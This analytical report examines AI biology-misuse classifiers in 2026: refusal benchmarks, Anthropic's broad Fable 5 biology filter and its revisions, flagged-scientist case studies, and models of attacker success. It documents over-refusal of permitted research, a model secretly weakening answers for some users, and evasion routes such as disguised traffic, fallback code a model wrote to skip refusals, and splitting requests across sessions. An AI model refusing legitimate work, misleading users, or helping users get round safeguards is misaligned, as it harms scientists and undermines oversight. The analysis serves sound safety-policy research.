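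Repeated flags are therefore good evidence only if the company compares the user with people who do similar work. Other evidence, such as concealment, can help. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic closed several accounts in 2026 without knowing whether the users' intentions were benign. The users had hidden where they were and what they were working on, which most scientists who set off false alarms presumably don't do.

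Bans may also fail to stop attackers. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, expresses doubt that banning users will be effective. If a determined attacker can return under another account, bans most affect legitimate users, who had no reason to prepare for one.

Experts may disagree about which flags were correct. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments in cases Anthropic had made public were basic biology, as Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports. A company that counted those cases as true positives would calculate a higher precision than Andersen would.

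### Missing figures and outside tests

Anthropic's two papers on constitutional classifiers report refusal rates for general traffic, but not precision in production or refusal rates for working scientists. The AI Lab Watch post cites a score of 84% for OpenAI's monitor on ChatGPT agent, but that score comes from a test set and doesn't show how often the monitor interrupts real users.

Outsiders can't measure these rates directly because they don't have the traffic, but they can send the same harmless research tasks to many models and count the refusals. BioSecBench-Refusal, the closest thing to an independent measurement, adapted 61 routine tasks from published life-science research and ran each one three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, with Anthropic's Opus models refusing the most.

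The team also counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model itself. For most combinations, the filter accounted for most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The filter still blocked 40% when the team asked GPT-5.5 only to judge whether each task was safe to accept.

Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. Systems that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), so the stricter systems weren't generally better at telling the two apart. The team attributes the higher refusal rate on routine tasks to filters reacting to words such as "pathogen", which were common in those tasks, while the hazards were in attached data files.

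These rates are much higher than a biologist would get in ordinary use. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* includes many tasks chosen with alarming vocabulary, and says that even an ideal system might refuse some of them. It was also written mainly by people at two biotech companies, whose own research the filters can interrupt. In the paper, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware described his daily experience with AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". His account fits the test results but isn't independent of them, because he helped write the test.

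*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched questions. It has 47 sets of three protein-design requests, with the same kind of task in each set but a different target. In one set, the harmless target is EGFR, a human protein that many cancer drugs act on, and the most sensitive target is a bacterial toxin. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard covers nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous requests. These models refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless requests. Evidently, a model can refuse the dangerous requests in this test without refusing most of the harmless ones.

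It is harder to say how many of those refusals came from classifiers. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's refusals came mainly from the systems around its models, partly because 99.8% of them fell under the same reason code. Changing a model's standing instructions also moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models they tested, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other companies' models. A filter outside the model would be less sensitive to those instructions, so this is reasonable but indirect evidence for their view.

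Refusals are less common when the questions cover biology more broadly. In *BioTIER* (2026), most of the 52 models tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. This is compatible with the high refusal rates in the other tests, because a question about photosynthesis is much less likely to trigger a filter than a request to design a protein that binds a toxin. General guard models can also block harmless technical requests. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3% of 300 harmless protein prompts.

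Companies could fill the main gaps fairly cheaply. A company can estimate precision from flagged conversations alone, without knowing how much misuse its classifiers miss. If biologists read 400 flagged conversations chosen at random and judged all of them harmless, the company could be 95% confident that precision was below about 0.75%. To estimate how often its classifiers flag scientists, it could run the standard classifiers on the traffic of researchers it has already vetted, without blocking anything, as Anthropic did with general traffic in December 2025. It would need the researchers' permission, and vetted users may do riskier work than the average biologist. Neither figure would help an attacker get past the classifiers.

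## Claude Fable 5: a broad biology filter and its narrowing in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a much broader filter than the weapons classifiers described so far. It sent most biology and chemistry requests, including those unrelated to weapons, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August and again in November, but it still covers most biology research.

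Anthropic used the wide filter in addition to the narrower one. The Fable 5 system card lists it among several new safeguards that supplement the ASL-3 classifiers, which Anthropic uses on all its recent top models. A student who asked Fable how cells divide would probably set off the wide filter and get an answer from Opus. Someone who asked for help turning a virus into a weapon would also set it off, but Opus's own safeguards should block the request.

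### Two reasons for a wider filter

Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, the company said it was no longer certain this was enough, and gave two reasons.

The first was concern about well-resourced malicious actors who want help with very risky biological research. They can disguise their questions as ordinary research, so a filter that catches only recognisable weapons requests would miss many of them. Anthropic later cited the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. That is evidence that such actors exist, though it doesn't show that they would use a commercial chatbot.

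The second reason was that models had become better at real scientific tasks. In Anthropic's example, its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The test used unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable's class did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic points out that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is weaker evidence about the more complex traits that a weapons maker would care about.

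Neither reason depended on the model having reached CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two capability levels for these weapons. Anthropic judged that it hadn't, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For these reasons, Anthropic wanted the filter to cover more of biology. The filter also caught questions about cell division because Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly and didn't yet have a classifier that could separate risky research from harmless biology. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

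### Under 5% of sessions, but most biology requests

Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is for all the new classifiers combined, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

Even if fewer than 5% of all sessions fall back to Opus, as published, a biologist might never get a biology answer from Fable. For example, if 2% of sessions were about biology (an invented number) and every one of them fell back, the total could still be under 5%. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

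Users immediately noticed how broad the filter was. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider reporter asked Fable about types of cancer and about how cancer misinformation spreads online. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice that Fable's safety measures flag most cybersecurity and biology topics and may flag "safe, normal content as well". The misinformation question is hardly about biology, so the filter seems to have reacted to the subject of cancer rather than to what the reporter wanted to know. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer Zvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

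The restrictions also conflicted with how Anthropic presented the model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable at launch as a tool for drug discovery, then faced a backlash for rerouting biological and chemical research. The announcement included impressive results in drug design and genomics, but Anthropic's scientists had obtained them with Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, so a drug researcher who signed up for Fable couldn't expect to repeat them.

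Some of the anger was about a different safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would give weaker answers to people working on advanced AI development without telling them. Biology users, by contrast, knew when they had been switched. According to the system card's list of changes, Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a fallback to Opus by 11 June.

### An anonymous biologist's objections

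The US government soon interrupted the launch for other reasons. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after an export-control directive. Fable was available again by 2 July, when Harvey (2026) covered its return in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*. The public therefore used Fable with its original biology filter for about three days in June and five weeks in July and August.

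During the suspension, an anonymous biologist published a long critical guest post, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that safeguards like Fable's would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology might be enough to get every request refused. Nobody can check the biologist's credentials, but other evidence supports the complaint about blocked questions. The complaint about a user's history is plausible because Fable's classifiers read the user's stored memory as well as the latest message.

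The biologist also rejected the reasoning behind the filter. The biologist argued that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants special restrictions has to show that a particular technology does unusually great harm compared with its benefits, and thought Anthropic had described frightening possibilities without providing that evidence. The biologist added that more reasoning can't speed up biology very much, because researchers still have to run slow experiments on living systems.

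If slow experiments limit drug discovery, they presumably limit weapons work too, which weakens the case for filtering but also means that researchers lose less when they can't use the best model. The biologist nevertheless warned that regulation could hold back models that might greatly speed up the discovery of new therapies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning isn't the main obstacle.

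Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the post directly, but its August announcement covers much of the same ground. The company acknowledged many false positives and the frustration they caused. It maintained that the risk was serious, writing that its tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### What happens after a fallback

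For most people using Claude's own apps, the switch is automatic. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Claude reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the classifiers check the earlier messages again and the same one can trigger them. Users often have to edit the original question first.

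The classifiers also check files, search results and material from connected services. A teacher who asks Fable to tidy the formatting of a virology handout could therefore lose access to Fable because of the handout's content, even though the request isn't about biology.

Users who don't want an Opus answer can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or send it to another model. On the API, Fable returns a reason for stopping instead of an answer unless the developer has set up a fallback.

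Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before Fable has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. A scientist who submitted 200,000 tokens of papers to Fable 5.1 through the API and was blocked would pay about $2 at the standard price, plus the cost of any Opus answer. Anthropic's reasons are that the charge makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and that biology is among the categories where false positives were rarest as of September 2026.

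The second reason is that Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if its rules are supposed to allow the content. If the rules block drug design, blocking an honest drug designer isn't a false positive, so the false positive rate can be very low even when many legitimate scientists can't use the model.

Fallbacks also made the model harder to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. To find Fable's own score, testers had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus had done. A laboratory that runs long automated analyses would have to check its logs too to know which model produced its results.

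### The August revision

Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier on 7 August. The rewritten constitution described harmless uses in detail so the classifier would allow them. After experts commented on the new rules, Anthropic retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic's data policy may have helped. At launch, the company had required all customers to let it keep their Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It promised not to train new Claude models on this traffic.

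Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that arranges biology requests from harmless to harmful in four groups: clearly benign requests, a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, dual-use requests, and clearly harmful requests. The classifier blocks the last three groups, including the safety margin as a precaution.

The August update moved the start of the safety margin much closer to dual-use requests. Questions about what a blood test result means fell inside the margin at launch, but Fable should now usually answer them. Anthropic expected the same for questions about symptoms and questions from biology students, and promised doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. The update didn't eliminate the margin, so some harmless requests still set off the classifier.

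The filter still blocked dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The help page also lists drug design, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist would therefore have noticed little improvement at work, even if Fable had become much better at answering everyday health questions.

By then, Anthropic had switched the model that answers blocked requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that biology questions put directly to Opus 5 don't fall back to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in this field than Fable. With a better fallback model, users lose less when the classifier blocks a harmless request, even if the classifier itself hasn't changed.

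### Two meanings of "85% fewer"

Anthropic found in its own tests that the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Less than a month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead described the result as an 85% drop in how often the classifiers fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These statements can describe different changes. Suppose users set off 1,000 biology fallbacks a day at launch, 600 with elementary or medical questions and 400 with research questions. Under the September description, the 600 drop to 90 and the 400 stay, so the total falls to 490, a reduction of only 51%.

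The August description, if it is accurate, reveals something about the original filter. Anthropic meant the new classifier to keep blocking dual-use and harmful requests. If it does, and the total still fell by 85%, those requests can't have made up more than about 15% of the fallbacks at launch. At least 85% of the people whom the original filter sent to a weaker model would then have been asking something that Anthropic itself considers acceptable. (The estimate is rough, since the new classifier may also miss some dual-use requests that the old one caught.)

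A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many harmless requests still trigger a fallback. Drops from 40% to 6% and from 10% to 1.5% are both reductions of 85%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate before or after the change, or the recall for harmful or dual-use requests.

The missing recall figures matter more for safety. Raising the threshold alone would have reduced false alarms but also lowered recall. Anthropic did more than that, and it reports the new version better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones. But outsiders would need the recall of both versions to judge whether the narrower filter protects as well as the old one. Anthropic could publish those two numbers without revealing anything about how to get past the filter.

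### Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

The table summarises the changes to Fable's biology filter.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Biology requests that fall back | Answering model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Most requests | Opus 4.8 | None |
| 7 August | Revised classifier | Dual-use research, plus a safety margin | Opus 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks than at launch |
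| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Life-science research and development | Opus 5 | Same 85%, for elementary and medical questions |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Most research tasks | Opus 5 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic did not loosen its biology restrictions further in Fable 5.1, and research biology remained restricted. It concentrated on cybersecurity, where it began to let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

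The next reduction came with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that, in early testing across three of Anthropic's products, biology blocks fell by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1, cybersecurity blocks by about 60%, and blocks of all kinds by about 55%. If biology and cybersecurity accounted for nearly all the blocks, these rounded figures imply that biology's share rose from about a quarter with Fable 5.1 to about a third with Fable 5.2, because cybersecurity blocks fell more. Anthropic claims that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

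The underlying model became more capable over the same period. In the system card for version 5.2, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic describes a test in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. These results support keeping some filter on research biology, but they don't show how wide it should be.

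Opus 5.5, released in September, makes it harder to treat Opus models as a safer fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. At least on this task, a model from a cheaper line had overtaken one that Anthropic offered only to vetted users. That may be why Fable 5.2 still sends biology requests to the older Opus 5. The result also suggests that, as its models improve, Anthropic will have to restrict biology on more of them or accept that the restrictions on Fable protect less.

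The filter has little effect on performance outside the restricted subjects. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a general test of scientific computing work, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For protein design, Anthropic's comparison includes a score only for Mythos.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers who need the blocked capabilities a version of Mythos with looser biology safeguards. The program began by invitation for selected US organisations, according to R&D World, and was accepting applications by November.

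On GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI's topic classifiers only select conversations for its reasoning monitor to check, so a biology topic alone doesn't get a request blocked. OpenAI's filters can still stop a lot of ordinary science, as the BioSecBench-Refusal results for GPT-5.5 showed. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a before-and-after figure for its biology filter, so outsiders can't tell whether their filters became wider or narrower during the year.

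## What classifiers have flagged in real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which people used Anthropic's models for biological research. These cases give some information about who sets off a weapons classifier and what they wanted, which refusal rates don't show. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. None of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

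### A grant application for chikungunya research

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The project concerned how the virus spreads and evades the immune system.

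Work of this kind is dual-use, and Anthropic's staff were also worried because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. According to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Attempts to Use AI for Biological Weapons Research*, the company couldn't verify whether the purpose was defensive or offensive. The military location doesn't prove that it was offensive, since armies also want to protect their soldiers from mosquito-borne diseases.

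Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with these requests, Anthropic investigated and found that they came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers disguised where the traffic came from. They had also built their own fallback, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

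Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The developers then improved their fallback so that sensitive biology questions would skip Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, after the developers described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A biology classifier would have had little to flag in that request, because it was about software.

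Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya research itself, which led Anthropic to infer that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The original block supports the company's conclusion that its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they are designed to restrict, but they did not block the later editing, which fits poorly with that conclusion. They may have allowed it because the later documents described the changes to the virus in milder terms.

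### The other four cases

| Field of research | Help the user wanted | What raised the alarm | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Writing a grant application | The classifier, then the link to a military institute | Blocked the original requests |
| Bird flu in mammals | Planning studies, analysing data, editing | Not stated | Didn't stop the work on two weaker models |
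| Poxviruses and the immune system | Drafting a whole grant application | Not stated | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms | Cataloguing and designing molecules | Not stated | Mostly allowed it |
| Toxins | Redesigning toxins on a computer, writing progress reports | Not stated | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but it explains what first alerted it only for the chikungunya application. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic gets leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Any of these could have led to the other cases. Account information may have helped identify the poxvirus case, because the account's operators had logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

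The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Research on how these viruses adapt to mammals could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create one. The researcher did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are less capable than Anthropic's leading models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave only limited help, mostly clerical. It credits the classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the researcher on the weaker ones. That may be right, but people also choose small models because they cost less. A record of blocked attempts on a stronger model would be better evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

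In the poxvirus case, a much more capable model, Opus 5, drafted the entire application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier allowed the work. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

The venom and toxin researchers described largely medical goals, such as new painkillers. These goals are believable, since doctors treat migraine with tiny doses of botulinum toxin, which was once a candidate weapon. Anthropic says the classifier let most of this work through by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these scientists were designing new compounds.

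The toxin researcher also asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports for a national research programme. This could be a sign of concealment or of ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

Anthropic banned the accounts in these last two cases for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. The bans are therefore not evidence that Anthropic judged the research itself to be weapons work.

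### What the text of an exchange leaves out

A classifier that reads one exchange has only the text of the request and the answer. In the chikungunya case, that text was enough to identify gain-of-function research on a virus, but not to establish who would do the work or what they would use it for. An applicant can name an institution, but the classifier can't verify the claim.

Scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of those researchers had honestly explained the project to a chatbot, the explanation would have been wrong.

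A simplified calculation shows how much the text can contribute. Suppose that one in 1,000 grant applications in some field serves a weapons programme, and that this one is worded just like the others. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among weapons projects as among harmless ones. If both kinds of project use the same wording, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999 however accurate the classifier is. If a hidden location combined with a military institute is 20 times as common among weapons projects, the odds rise to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. That is a good reason to investigate, but about 98% of the people investigated would be innocent. (All these numbers are invented.)

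Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its cases and wants to combine classifiers with information about accounts and institutions, stored conversations that staff can examine, and special access for trusted users. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety*, which concerns violence in general, that its automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance, so people review the context.

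Human reviewers don't always agree either. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That goes well beyond what Anthropic claims. The published facts fit both Weber's reading and the virologist Kristian Andersen's view that many or all of the experiments were basic biology.

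### Projects spread over many conversations

Anthropic's exchange classifier uses the earlier part of a conversation as context, but a long project rarely fits into one conversation. A scientist might use one chat to find papers, another to analyse data and a third to edit a draft, with no intention of hiding anything. Someone who wants to hide a project can split it up the same way.

The best evidence that dividing work across sessions matters comes from cases outside biology in the same report. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building malicious software, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets divided its work so that no session revealed the full aim. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for divided requests, so the size of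 the effect is unknown.

According to NTI, OpenAI's biological safeguards look for prolonged misuse partly for this reason. Published results are harder to find for such methods than for single exchanges. The hackathon project BioGuard caught fewer than a third of the harmful conversations in its makers' test, which doesn't show whether a system could connect separate conversations by the same person.

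Connecting conversations by account works only if each account belongs to one person. The account in the poxvirus case was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that treated them as one user would mix the poxvirus project with the other customers' conversations. If one customer used several relays, each account would contain only part of that customer's project.

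OpenAI's user identifiers are meant to distinguish the people who share an account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may block an identifier for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Honest developers can do this, but a reseller whose business is getting around restrictions has no reason to. OpenAI also can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so it can't reverse a mistaken block.

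Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. This approach groups requests by project, which a classifier reading single exchanges can't do. It requires stored conversations and a list of institutions to look for, so it would probably miss a person working alone.

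### Questions about poisons and pathogens on ChatGPT

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based partly on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. It reported that OpenAI had detected or otherwise learned of hundreds of users who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

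Unlike the requests in the chikungunya case, many of these got answers, so users already had the information by the time they were banned. Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees thought high school biology students could follow some of the instructions. Pearl notes that the newspaper doesn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the requests, so it is unclear whether a classifier flagged them at the time or staff found them later.

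At least one user reportedly revealed a motive. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked how to prepare ricin, got a detailed explanation, and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents. A filter could have flagged the request without that statement, because there is hardly any innocent reason to ask for instructions for preparing ricin.

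These users seem much closer than Anthropic's virologists to the non-experts developers first had in mind. Classifiers should be better at stopping them, because a plain request for a poison is usually enough to justify a block. The reported answers are therefore a more worrying failure than the venom research that Anthropic's classifier allowed by design.

OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't notify the police. It told the newspaper that it does report credible, real-world dangers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that people had sent similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to the Romanian account, it wasn't clear whether those people were really trying to make weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. US law generally doesn't require these companies to report such requests.

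### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

Nobody can calculate Anthropic's detection rate, or recall, without knowing how many cases it missed. Its five cases would be a detection rate of 100% if it had missed none and 1% if it had missed 495. The report contains no evidence for choosing between these figures, because a company can't describe cases it doesn't know about.

Anthropic chose the five cases from those it found because they were the most notable and novel, and it says they aren't typical misuse. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, each biology case involved a suspected link to a government or military in a restricted country, or an attempt to hide the user's location and identity. A person with dangerous plans but an ordinary account and an address in a supported country might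 not have attracted the same attention.

Outsiders can't check the descriptions. Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of the countries and institutions because naming them could expose the scientists to harm. Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez reviewed the report before publication, but reviewing a report is different from examining the conversations behind it. Anthropic also uses the cases to argue for policies it had already adopted, such as storing conversations and vetting biologists. The cases may still be true, but Anthropic's interest in them is a reason to want an independent review.

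Anthropic has studied cyber misuse more systematically than biological misuse. Its Frontier Red Team analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse over one year. With a similar count for biology, readers could judge how unusual the five published cases are.

Anthropic could use the 30-day search to estimate a rough detection rate. It selected that activity by institution, so it could count how many of the dual-use projects its classifiers had also flagged. If 10 of the 35 projects were dual-use and the classifiers had flagged 3 of them (the 10 and the 3 are invented), the estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The estimate would apply only to those institutions, but it would account for projects that the classifiers had missed.

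## Does blocking answers make weapons work harder?

A classifier could catch every weapons request without making weapons harder to build. A person whose request it blocked might find the answer in a textbook, or might have failed in the laboratory even with the answer. Blocking helps most when people do much better with a model than without one. Researchers have illustrated that benefit with simple probability and have run trials with novices, but the trials used only models from 2025.

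### A project of many steps

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues treat a weapons project as a series of *N* steps that must all succeed. They assume a step has a 95% chance of success if the AI model's answer is as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% if it has half the detail, and 5% otherwise. Based on the best participant in Anthropic's first bounty, they also assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a fully detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the rest.

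A smaller example uses the same 60% and 40% but assumes success chances of 0.9 after a detailed answer and 0.5 after a partial one. Over 20 steps,

chance per step with classifiers = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

chance of finishing without classifiers = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

chance of finishing with classifiers = 0.74²⁰ ≈ 0.24%

The classifiers lower the chance of success at each step from 90% to 74%, which makes finishing the whole project 50 times less likely.

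With the paper's numbers and a process of 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 7.7% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 36,000, which is closer to four and a half.

The calculation is an illustration, and its 60% figure is meant to be pessimistic, partly because it comes from the best of more than 100 participants, who also got feedback on their answers. But that participant was attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. If a classifier refused little enough ordinary traffic to be deployed, a skilled attacker might get detailed answers more than 60% of the time.

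### What happens when the assumptions change

The factor of 50 is fragile. The table changes one assumption at a time in the 20-step example.

| Version of the example | Finish without classifiers | Finish with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 0.24% | 50 times |
| One retry at each step | 82% | 25% | 3.3 times |
| Two retries at each step | 98% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 60% of attackers get every answer in detail, the rest only partial answers | 12% | 7.3% | 1.7 times |
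| Other sources raise the chance after a partial answer to 0.7 | 12% | 1.9% | 6.4 times |
| Only 10 steps depend on the model | 12% | 1.7% | 7.1 times |
| Only 5 steps depend on the model | 12% | 4.6% | 2.7 times |
| Only 2 steps depend on the model | 12% | 8.2% | 1.5 times |

Retries make the largest difference. The two retry rows assume that the attacker notices each failure, has the resources to repeat the step, and gets a new chance of a detailed answer each time. But a novice may not notice a failure until much later, and a laboratory step can take days or weeks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions.

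The fourth row keeps the 60% but drops the assumption that the attempts to get each answer succeed or fail independently. If a jailbreak works on every question for the people who have it, most of the protection disappears. This result is a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It also means that an average success rate from a bounty can't be used in the calculation without knowing how the successes were distributed.

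The steps in a real project also differ in difficulty. A classifier achieves very little by withholding detail about a step that any careful person could manage, but more than the average suggests if it withholds the detail that decides whether the hardest step works. Bounty participants got some questions answered much more easily than others, but nobody has published a comparison of how easily each question was answered with how much a real project would depend on the answer.

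The last three rows assume that steps that don't depend on the model have a 0.9 chance of success whatever the model does. These might be steps the attacker already knows how to do, or manual work that written answers don't help with. The reduction is then (0.9/0.74)^*k*, where *k* is the number of steps that depend on the model. Each of those steps contributes a factor of only about 1.22, so the reduction is large only when there are many of them.

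The calculation also compares only a guarded model with an unguarded one, leaving out people who have no model and rely on other sources. Suppose the internet alone gives a 0.7 chance of success at each step. Someone without a model would then finish all 20 steps about 0.08% of the time, compared with 1.9% for someone using the guarded model. The classifiers would have made success about six times less likely than with the unguarded model, but the attacker would still be about 24 times as likely to succeed as someone without a model.

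### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Experiments are needed to find out how many steps depend on a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

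The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could attempt each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

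The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

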